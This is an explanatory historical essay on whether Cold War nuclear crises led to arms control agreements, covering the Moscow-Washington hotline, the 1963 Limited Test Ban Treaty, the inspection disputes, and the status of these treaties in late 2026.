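# Nuclear crises and the arms control agreements that followed them

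## The crises and agreements in outline

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Between 1962 and 1991 they also signed agreements that limited those weapons, their testing and their spread to other countries. Some of the agreements followed crises in which the two governments had come close to war. The best known of these is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the steps towards using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, when some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.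 Historians still disagree about how dangerous that episode was.

A nuclear crisis might well frighten leaders into negotiating arms control agreements. But the agreements also had causes other than fear, and some came so many years after the nearest crisis that the connection needs proof.

### Why enemies limit their weapons

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would lose more than it could gain. With nuclear weapons, this depends on a second-strike capability, which means that enough weapons would survive an enemy's first strike to destroy the enemy in return. Once both sides have this capability, neither can win a war by attacking first.

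Each side still had reasons to keep building. The other's missiles might one day become accurate enough to destroy its own in their silos, and a working missile defence might stop any that survived. Neither government knew for certain what the other was developing, so both planned for the worst. The same situation gave them reasons to cooperate. Both wanted to avoid a war that neither could win, including one that began by accident or through a misread signal, and each could expect any new weapon it deployed to provoke an expensive response.

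Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit weapons, tests or dangerous practices, short of disarming. The Congressional Research Service's treaty catalogue, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), uses a classic definition: military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Such cooperation does not require trust. Each government mostly gains knowledge of the other side's forces, which lets it plan for the arsenal that exists rather than the worst one it can imagine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* likewise attributes the benefit to predictability and to the costly build-ups that both sides avoid.

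Critics in the United States have long objected that the country should not restrain its own forces in exchange for a promise it cannot force the other side to keep. The catalogue reports this objection and adds that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces very much, though the negotiations were often one of the few channels open between the two governments. An agreement that requires little change from either side can be explained without a preceding crisis.

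Arms control agreements can limit different things. Some cap the number of weapons, as New START did. That 2010 US-Russian treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Others abolish a whole class of weapon, restrict missile defences, or ban tests in certain places or above a certain size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits which states may have nuclear weapons. Other agreements only regulate conduct, for example by requiring each side to give notice before it launches a missile. Russia and the United States said in 2023 that they would keep giving such notice under a 1988 agreement, even as the checks under New START were breaking down.

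### The problem of checking

Negotiators usually got stuck on verification, or how each side would know that the other was complying. A state can check from outside with its own satellites, sensors and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. It can also send people to look, which is called on-site inspection. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a distant seismograph.

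Inspection would have closed some of these gaps, but for most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused it or offered very little. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kimball and Boese (2003) write that the Kremlin feared inspectors would be spies, while American weapons scientists and military leaders feared the Soviets would cheat on any ban without them.

The parties often limited what they could observe. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them, but not underground. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range forces, the parties counted each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads and multiplied that number by the launchers they could observe. New START dropped this formula and let each side declare its real total, which worked because each could make up to 18 short-notice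 inspections a year.

Both countries suspended those visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then declined to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. For almost six years before it expired, New START operated without the inspections that had made its limits believable.

Testing raises the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground tests too. Its monitoring network is planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, about 90 per cent of which are running, according to the Congressional Research Service, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. The United States is still working on ways to detect hidden tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives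 in a tunnel to imitate a nuclear test in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. US officials suspect China of using this method.

### From signature to binding treaty

After a treaty is signed, it binds the United States only once two thirds of the senators present consent, the president ratifies it, and the parties exchange or deposit the formal documents. The 1963 treaty completed these steps in nine weeks. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, ministers signed it on 5 August, and the Senate held long hearings and almost three weeks of floor debate before voting on 24 September. The treaty received 80 votes in favour, fourteen more than it needed, and 19 against. President Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, and it took effect three days later.

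Washington and Moscow signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to stop underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990. Michael Krepon recalls, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, that the treaty was still stalled during the Reagan years because senators and officials were arguing about Soviet cheating. In 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty received 48 votes in the Senate, 19 short of the 67 it needed.

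The two-thirds rule means that 34 senators can block any treaty, so presidents have had to bargain for votes and have looked for ways around the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that the executive branch may make political commitments that are not legally binding and may need no Senate vote, though in 2010 the Senate declared that further arms reductions should come only by treaty. The executive branch can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. It took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote.

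### The agreements and where they stand

The main agreements of the period are listed below, each with the last US-Soviet nuclear crisis before it. Months are counted from the end of the crisis to the signing and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Last crisis before it | Agreement | Signed | Months between | What it limited | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 | 8 | No weapons; set up a direct line between the capitals | Never ended; later agreements modernised the line |
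| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 9 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Yes, with no end date |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | NPT | 1 July 1968 | 68 | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Yes, with 191 parties |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | SALT I (interim agreement and ABM Treaty) | 26 May 1972 | 115 | Long-range missile launchers; missile defences | No; the interim agreement expired in 1977 and the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
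| Nuclear alert, October 1973 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 8 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Yes, since 1990 |
| Nuclear alert, October 1973 | SALT II | 18 June 1979 | 68 | Long-range missiles and bombers | No; never ratified |
| War scare, November 1983 | INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 49 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No; the US withdrew in August 2019 |
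| War scare, November 1983 | START I | 31 July 1991 | 93 | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | No; expired in December 2009 |

Only three of the eight agreements came within a year of a crisis, and one of those, the hotline, set no limits on arms. The other five followed a crisis by more than four years. A short gap does not prove a link. The 1974 treaty came eight months after the alert of October 1973, but also after a decade of argument about underground tests.

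The surviving agreements deal with testing, the spread of weapons and communication, while those that capped the superpowers' own arsenals are no longer in force. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), New START replaced START I after that treaty expired, and itself expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its limits after that date if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, President Trump wrote that Washington should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Six days later, Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

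Strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons have gone without a treaty cap before. SALT I's interim agreement expired in 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I entered into force only in late 1994, so for much of the time between 1977 and 1994 the caps depended on political promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) therefore slightly oversimplifies when it calls the present gap the first since 1972. Unlike then, no successor treaty is under negotiation now.

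On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Trump has long wanted such talks with both countries, but China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Washington advocacy group, pointed out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same declaration in 2022 with stronger words on disarmament.

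Nuclear testing may also resume. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he intended to restart American nuclear tests, the first since 1992, because Russia and China were testing in secret, which both deny. Putin replied that Russia would follow any full American test and had its Arctic test site prepared as a precaution. By September 2026 neither country had carried out its threat. Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry said it was still observing the 1990 moratorium, but called the comprehensive test ban treaty's prospects of entering into force "foggy". The treaty now has 179 ratifications, but it cannot enter into force until all of 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counted nine still missing,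 including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

### Four questions for each case

The arms control agreements signed between 1962 and 1991 came in bursts. The hotline and the test ban came within seven weeks of each other in the summer of 1963, but after SALT II in 1979 the two governments signed no new limit on nuclear weapons for eight years. A window is a period when leaders on both sides are able and willing to conclude agreements that were blocked before. Either government can close it alone. Four questions help to test the claim that crises open windows. Did the proposal exist before the crisis? Do the people who signed say that the crisis moved them? What else explains the agreement? What ended the period of cooperation?

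The date of a proposal helps show how much a crisis could have contributed to the resulting agreement. Moscow first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, seven years before the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and London proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in September 1961. The crisis therefore did not supply the idea of a test ban. It may have removed an obstacle to one, but supporting that claim requires identifying the obstacle and explaining how the crisis removed it.

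Testimony from the signatories is the most direct evidence, but it needs careful handling. A private letter written within weeks of a crisis is stronger evidence than a memoir written twenty years later. A speech meant to win votes is weaker than both. Kennedy believed that he needed strong public support to get the test ban through the Senate, and a treaty is easier to promote as a step back from war than as a deal about fallout. A leader's silence proves little, since leaders do not always admit that they were afraid.

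The agreements also have explanations other than the crises. By Kimball and Boese's count, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and the public in many countries was angry about radioactive fallout before the missiles in Cuba became known. Fear of war and fear of fallout both favoured the 1963 treaty, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. The Congressional Research Service traces the SALT talks to the Soviet Union's rough equality in long-range weapons and its first missile defences, and mentions no crisis.

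Because fear fades, the way cooperation ended can help show what had sustained it. If cooperation declined as memories of the crisis weakened, that is some evidence that fear had sustained it. If an invasion or a change of leader ended it suddenly, the politics of the day probably mattered more. A crisis can also end cooperation. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the test ban talks then under way collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency.

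## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the hotline

The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days by the usual count, from 16 October 1962, when aides showed President Kennedy spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery to the public and ordered a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. Over the next six days each man tried to make the other back down without starting a war, and each had trouble finding out what the other intended.

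### Slow letters and stray aircraft

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that offered, in effect, to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that Washington needed more than twelve hours to receive and translate it. *Time* reported in April 1963 that some exchanges during the crisis had taken as long as seven hours. With either delay, a reply could arrive after the situation had changed.

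The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which added the demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers choosing between the contradictory letters by guessing what Moscow wanted.

Military incidents that day made the guessing more dangerous. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet officers there had fired without permission from Moscow, but nobody in Washington could know that. Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the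 plane for a nuclear bomber.

During the crisis, American warships dropped explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, the submarine's captain assumed that war had begun and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, and only the veto of Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, stopped him. The story relies on crew members' memories, which do not fully agree. American officials learned only decades later that the submarine had carried a nuclear torpedo, so this near miss cannot have influenced what they negotiated in 1963. A direct line between the capitals would not have reached the submarine, and could only have helped the two leaders explain a nuclear explosion at sea after it had happened.

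On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for the United States ending its blockade and promising not to invade the island. Kennedy also agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey within a few months, on condition that Moscow kept this secret. His brother Robert gave that assurance privately to the Soviet ambassador. The American missiles left Turkey in April 1963 without any official admission of a trade.

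Verification was a problem here too, because Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba. The two governments settled for what the Americans could see from outside the country. Kennedy announced in *The President's News Conference* (1962) of 20 November that Khrushchev would also withdraw his Il-28 bombers within 30 days and let the Americans observe and count them as they left. Kennedy lifted the blockade the same day.

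### From proposal to signature

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct line between the leaders to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, each raised it with the American government. In 1960 Gorkin suggested it to Khrushchev and to Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both were interested.

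Schelling saw a hotline as a way to limit or end a war, as well as to prevent one. Governments that wanted to keep a war limited would have to agree on the limits, and governments that had entered a nuclear war by accident would need a way to stop it. In either case, they would have to talk when ordinary communications were most likely to fail. Miller quotes Schelling's point that the facilities for this "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them".

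In 1961 Schelling led a panel on war by miscalculation for John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and it recommended a secure telephone between the two heads of government. Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved the idea and suggested that Kennedy raise it with Khrushchev at their summit in Vienna that June, but Kennedy did not. In a memorandum published with the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Vienna summit, George McGhee, a senior department official, attributed this only to "the press of other matters".

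McGhee wrote on 21 June 1961, expecting a crisis over Berlin within the year. He reasoned that at the height of such a crisis each side would be trying to judge whether the other was about to strike, and that a government that thought an attack probable might attack first. With a telephone line, they could correct a mistaken judgement in time. He also thought that proposing the line would help Washington in bargaining by showing Moscow how seriously it took the danger of nuclear war over Berlin. The crisis came that summer, but the governments still did not build the line.

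According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the proposal then became part of broader talks in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union were each presenting draft treaties on "general and complete disarmament". The American outline of 18 April 1962 called for rapid and reliable communications between heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of 15 March did not, but the Soviet Union added a similar clause on 16 July. It would not separate that clause from the rest of its programme, so the hotline had to wait for a general disarmament agreement, which was not close.

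On 12 December 1962, just over six weeks after the Cuban crisis ended, the United States gave the committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It listed several measures, including a direct link, that governments could adopt one at a time. The United States suggested keeping the link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, but saw no need to define every such case in advance. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Two diplomats at the Geneva talks, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, signed the memorandum of understanding on 20 June, according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

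The two governments chose teletype, which sends typed messages, instead of the telephone that Schelling's panel had proposed. Simon and Simon explain that officials feared a voice line would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and bad translation. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* adds that written messages gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the president had no red hotline telephone on his desk.

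Sources give different dates for the start of the hotline because the agreement took effect on signature, more than two months before the equipment was ready. *Moscow-Washington hot line up and running*, a press report of 26 August 1963, described successful tests and stated that the line was working. The line opened on 30 August 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the outbreak of the June 1967 war. Miller and Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* give the same date.

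### What the crisis changed

Kennedy's words before the crisis are the best evidence that it mattered to the creation of the hotline. On 23 July 1962, a reporter asked him whether he was making progress on a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He said he was not, and that communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ." Less than five months later his government was offering the line on its own. In June 1963, at American University in Washington, he said the line would help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions", a fair description of 26 and 27 October 1962.

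Still, what he said in July has some force. The Cuban crisis began because the Soviet government had secretly put missiles in Cuba and lied about it, and Soviet leaders could have told the same lie over a hotline. The events of October showed that two leaders who both wanted to avoid a war could have trouble telling each other so.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 suggests that fear alone does not explain the hotline. American officials were frightened then, they had a proposal, and Khrushchev was known to be interested, yet nothing came of it until the following spring, when the proposal went into the disarmament drafts. In the Cuban crisis, both leaders spent days waiting for each other's messages. Afterward, Washington stopped tying the link to a general disarmament treaty, and Moscow agreed to accept it separately. The crisis very probably caused the American change. Its effect on the Soviet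 government is harder to establish, because the main evidence is timing, and Moscow took almost four months to accept. Without Cuba, the two governments might well have built the line eventually, since neither objected to it in principle, but there is no sign that they were about to.

The hotline was also the easiest agreement available. Neither country had to give up a weapon. Each maintained the equipment on its own territory, and neither needed inspectors because the operators at the other end would notice a broken line. The memorandum of understanding did not need a Senate vote. In its announcement, the White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". The Republican Party complained in its 1964 platform that Kennedy had opened a hotline with an enemy before opening one with an ally.

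### The hotline in the June 1967 war

For almost four years the line carried test messages and, according to The Liberty Incident, a site that publishes declassified documents on the 1967 war, New Year greetings. In May 1967 Egypt, which the Soviet Union armed, sent troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Neither superpower used the line during these weeks, although it was meant for such emergencies. Israel attacked on 5 June. At 7:59 that morning, Washington time, the Pentagon received a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asking President Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Over the next six days the line carried twenty messages. By Simon and Simon's count, nineteen were between Kosygin and Johnson, and the other repeated a telegram from Rusk.

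Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted the first message in advance to gain time for its allies. The message was vague, proposed no Soviet action and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours. Kosygin had inspected the machine before the war and remarked that it might soon be needed. Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not have known what was happening on the battlefield, and the evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

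On other days the line worked as its designers had intended. On 6 June Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack. The Soviet government checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no such thing, and the accusations disappeared from the Soviet media. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, however, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the attack so that Moscow would not misread American fleet movements near the coast. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had.

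The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June. Israel was advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire, and Moscow had just broken off relations with it. Kosygin warned Johnson that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", and might then clash with the United States. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, the Soviet operators sent the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had a translation seventeen minutes later, at 9:05. The two men had exchanged six messages by noon.

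Johnson replied calmly, telling Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and was about to stop fighting, and made no threat in return. But he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast, as Miller reports from the recollections of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. The fighting ended that day, partly because Israel had already taken the Golan Heights. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to American restraint. The hotline made it easy for Kosygin to deliver an ultimatum and for Johnson to answer it before anyone had acted.

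Both governments had also used the line throughout the week to pressure and blame each other, and Washington kept using it this way. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow which, he later wrote, was meant "to keep up the pressure".

The hotline was fast, but the rest of each government still moved slowly, which caused a problem nobody had planned for. On 6 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Kosygin and Johnson exchanged messages repeating positions that their ambassadors at the United Nations had taken hours earlier. On 10 June, after the leaders had finished that day's exchange, a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. If the exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have decided whether to intervene before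 receiving his report.

### The accidents agreement and the upgrades

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed two agreements from the SALT negotiations. One added satellite circuits to the hotline, which entered service in 1978. The other, the accidents agreement, dealt with the kind of event that had frightened both governments on 27 October 1962. Each side promised to keep improving its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would tell the other at once about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also give notice of planned missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. The two governments promised to use the hotline for urgent messages of this kind, having left open in 1963 when it should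 be used.

On 17 July 1984 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add facsimile machines to the hotline, which could send maps, charts and drawings as well as text. Relations were poor and the two countries were not negotiating any limit on nuclear weapons, but improving the hotline did not weaken either side militarily. The hotline began carrying e-mail in 2008.

None of these changes met Schelling's wider purposes. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the hotline would not survive a large nuclear exchange. Two leaders therefore could not count on it to end a war once it had begun, although it could help them avoid one.

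## Whether the crisis caused the 1963 test ban

The governments that signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. While the hotline had faced only one obstacle, the test ban faced several, most of which existed before the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba.

### Fallout and the Geneva talks

On 28 February 1954 (1 March at the test site) the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15. Fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind from an explosion, made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. Fear of fallout then fed protest movements around the world, according to *The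 Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a commentary.

President Eisenhower wanted to respond. That May he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Pentagon insisted that the country needed tests to stay ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere.

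In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists from both sides whether a ban could be verified. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The posts would monitor ground tremors, sound waves, radio signals and radioactivity in the air. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

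On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried through some last tests, and negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. The resulting testing moratorium lasted until September 1961.

The experts' figures came under attack within months. American underground tests that autumn seemed to show that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and in January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets so. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles admitted privately that this would look like "a breach of faith". The new analysis was also wrong, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years. Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND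 Corporation, showed that a large enough underground cavity might make a 100-kiloton test register as half a kiloton. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that the United States would have to inspect every Soviet tremor of half-kiloton size, about 1,715 a year, to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests.

In January 1959 John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere but allowing underground testing until someone found a way to check it, a position that suited his agency. Dulles turned this down because he expected the Soviets to break off the talks and blame Washington. But on 13 April 1959 Eisenhower offered a similar ban, covering atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected the offer and held out for a complete ban. He did, however, propose that the parties agree on a fixed number of inspections each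 year, which would not need to be large, instead of the veto over each inspection that Moscow had been demanding.

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and at high altitude, along with underground tests big enough to register 4.75 on the seismic scale, or about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted on condition that nobody conducted smaller underground tests while scientists worked on detecting them, and in March Eisenhower agreed to such a halt for one year. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt at their Paris summit in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1.

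The agreement lost in Paris may have been less close than it seemed. Khrushchev had refused to give a number of inspections to anyone but another head of government, so the two sides had never compared figures. In July 1960 the Soviet delegation finally offered three a year, but the Americans and British wanted 20.

### Two years of tests

Kennedy's negotiators returned to Geneva in March 1961 with softer terms, but the Soviet delegation soon insisted that a test ban could come only as part of general disarmament. The Berlin crisis was building that summer. On 31 August Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it exploded the first device the next day. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with American officials and scientists, reports expert estimates that the Soviets had needed at least six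 months to prepare the test series.

On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with no international controls. According to Jacobson and Stein, the officials who drafted the offer mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow, and none of them seriously expected it to agree, although they were ready to carry out the ban. The offer still mattered later because the West had until then demanded some international machinery even for a partial ban, and it now accepted that each country's own instruments were enough to verify a ban on atmospheric tests.

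Khrushchev refused on 9 September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests six days later, and on 30 October the Soviets exploded a bomb of at least 50 megatons over the Arctic. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In November 1961, between these series, the Soviet Union itself proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, with each side relying on its own detection systems. The proposal included a moratorium on underground tests until the two sides agreed on a control system as part of general disarmament. The Americans and British rejected it because the Soviets had just broken one unsupervised moratorium and Washington did not want another. So a year before the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow had both offered to stop testing in the air but disagreed about underground tests.

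James Goodby, a young American official, decided early in 1962 that a complete ban was probably out of reach. In an interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he recalled drafting most of a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He and the British went through five drafts before the Pentagon saw it. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented it in Geneva alongside a new draft of a complete ban and told the Soviets, in Goodby's words, "Take one or the other." The Soviets accepted neither. Kennedy saw the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba seven weeks after the offer.

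### The argument over inspections

A complete ban would have let inspectors visit the sites of tremors that outside seismographs could not identify. Washington thought it needed to visit only enough of these sites to deter cheating. In 1960 it arrived at 20 inspections a year by taking a fifth of the unidentified Soviet tremors above the threshold, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year.

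The annual number that each side would accept in the Soviet Union moved as follows.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| From summer 1963 | 7 | None |

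The United States could ask for fewer on-site inspections for a reason unrelated to the Cuban crisis. In July 1962 a Pentagon research programme called VELA reported that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than previously estimated, so fewer inspections would give the same chance of detecting a secret test.

Khrushchev returned to an offer of two or three inspections in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, soon after the crisis. ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), the official history of the agency that handled these talks, calls the offer a political concession after the missile crisis. Khrushchev explained it differently, claiming that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that Washington would accept between two and four inspections. Dean denied it, and his interpreter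 backed him. Whoever was right, Khrushchev had gone back to the number he offered in 1960, and he went no further.

American, British and Soviet diplomats met in New York in January 1963, and the United States postponed its underground tests while they talked. Kennedy had authorised William Foster, the agency's head, to settle for five inspections. But the Soviets would discuss only two or three, and would not discuss what an inspection would involve. Goodby, who took part, said the Americans first wanted to know how freely a team could work, because good inspections would make a small number easier to defend. He doubted that the Senate would accept three on any terms. The talks failed, and the United States resumed underground testing on 8 February.

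In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one", and that Western scientists wanted inspections in order to send in spies. He had some grounds for this suspicion. American officials had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country, and a few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the West. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave another reason for refusing, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

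On 1 April the Americans and British proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. The Soviets stayed at two or three inspections and three stations. Some observers thought the difference was too small to justify a deadlock. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article that spring in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that a government asking for only seven visits had admitted it needed few. Foster's private limit of five was even closer to the Soviet figure. Burr and Montford doubt that splitting the difference would have produced a treaty, since other disputes underlay the disagreement over numbers. They are probably right, because Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors in the country and would tolerate two or three inspections at most.

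By 1965 instruments had improved enough that, according to ACDA, three inspections would have given the same chance of detection as seven would have in 1963. Foster suggested that Washington consider accepting the Soviet figure of two or three if Moscow renewed the offer, but Moscow never did.

### The speech and the Moscow talks

In April 1963 the prospects for a test ban were poor. Conservatives in both American parties were attacking the terms as too soft, the Joint Chiefs opposed them, and senior officials kept working for a complete ban mainly because they could see no alternative. Talks continued only because Macmillan, Kennedy and Khrushchev were writing to one another in private, while the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Washington and Moscow. Goodby thought Macmillan had done more than anyone to keep the effort going. When Goodby wanted Kennedy to consider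 an idea, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to London, and Macmillan passed it to Kennedy.

The letters led to an agreement to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in his speech at American University, in which he called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. *Izvestia*, the Soviet government newspaper, printed the whole text. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Goodby believed the promise on testing reassured Khrushchev after the confusion over inspections, because it came directly from someone who could speak for the whole American government.

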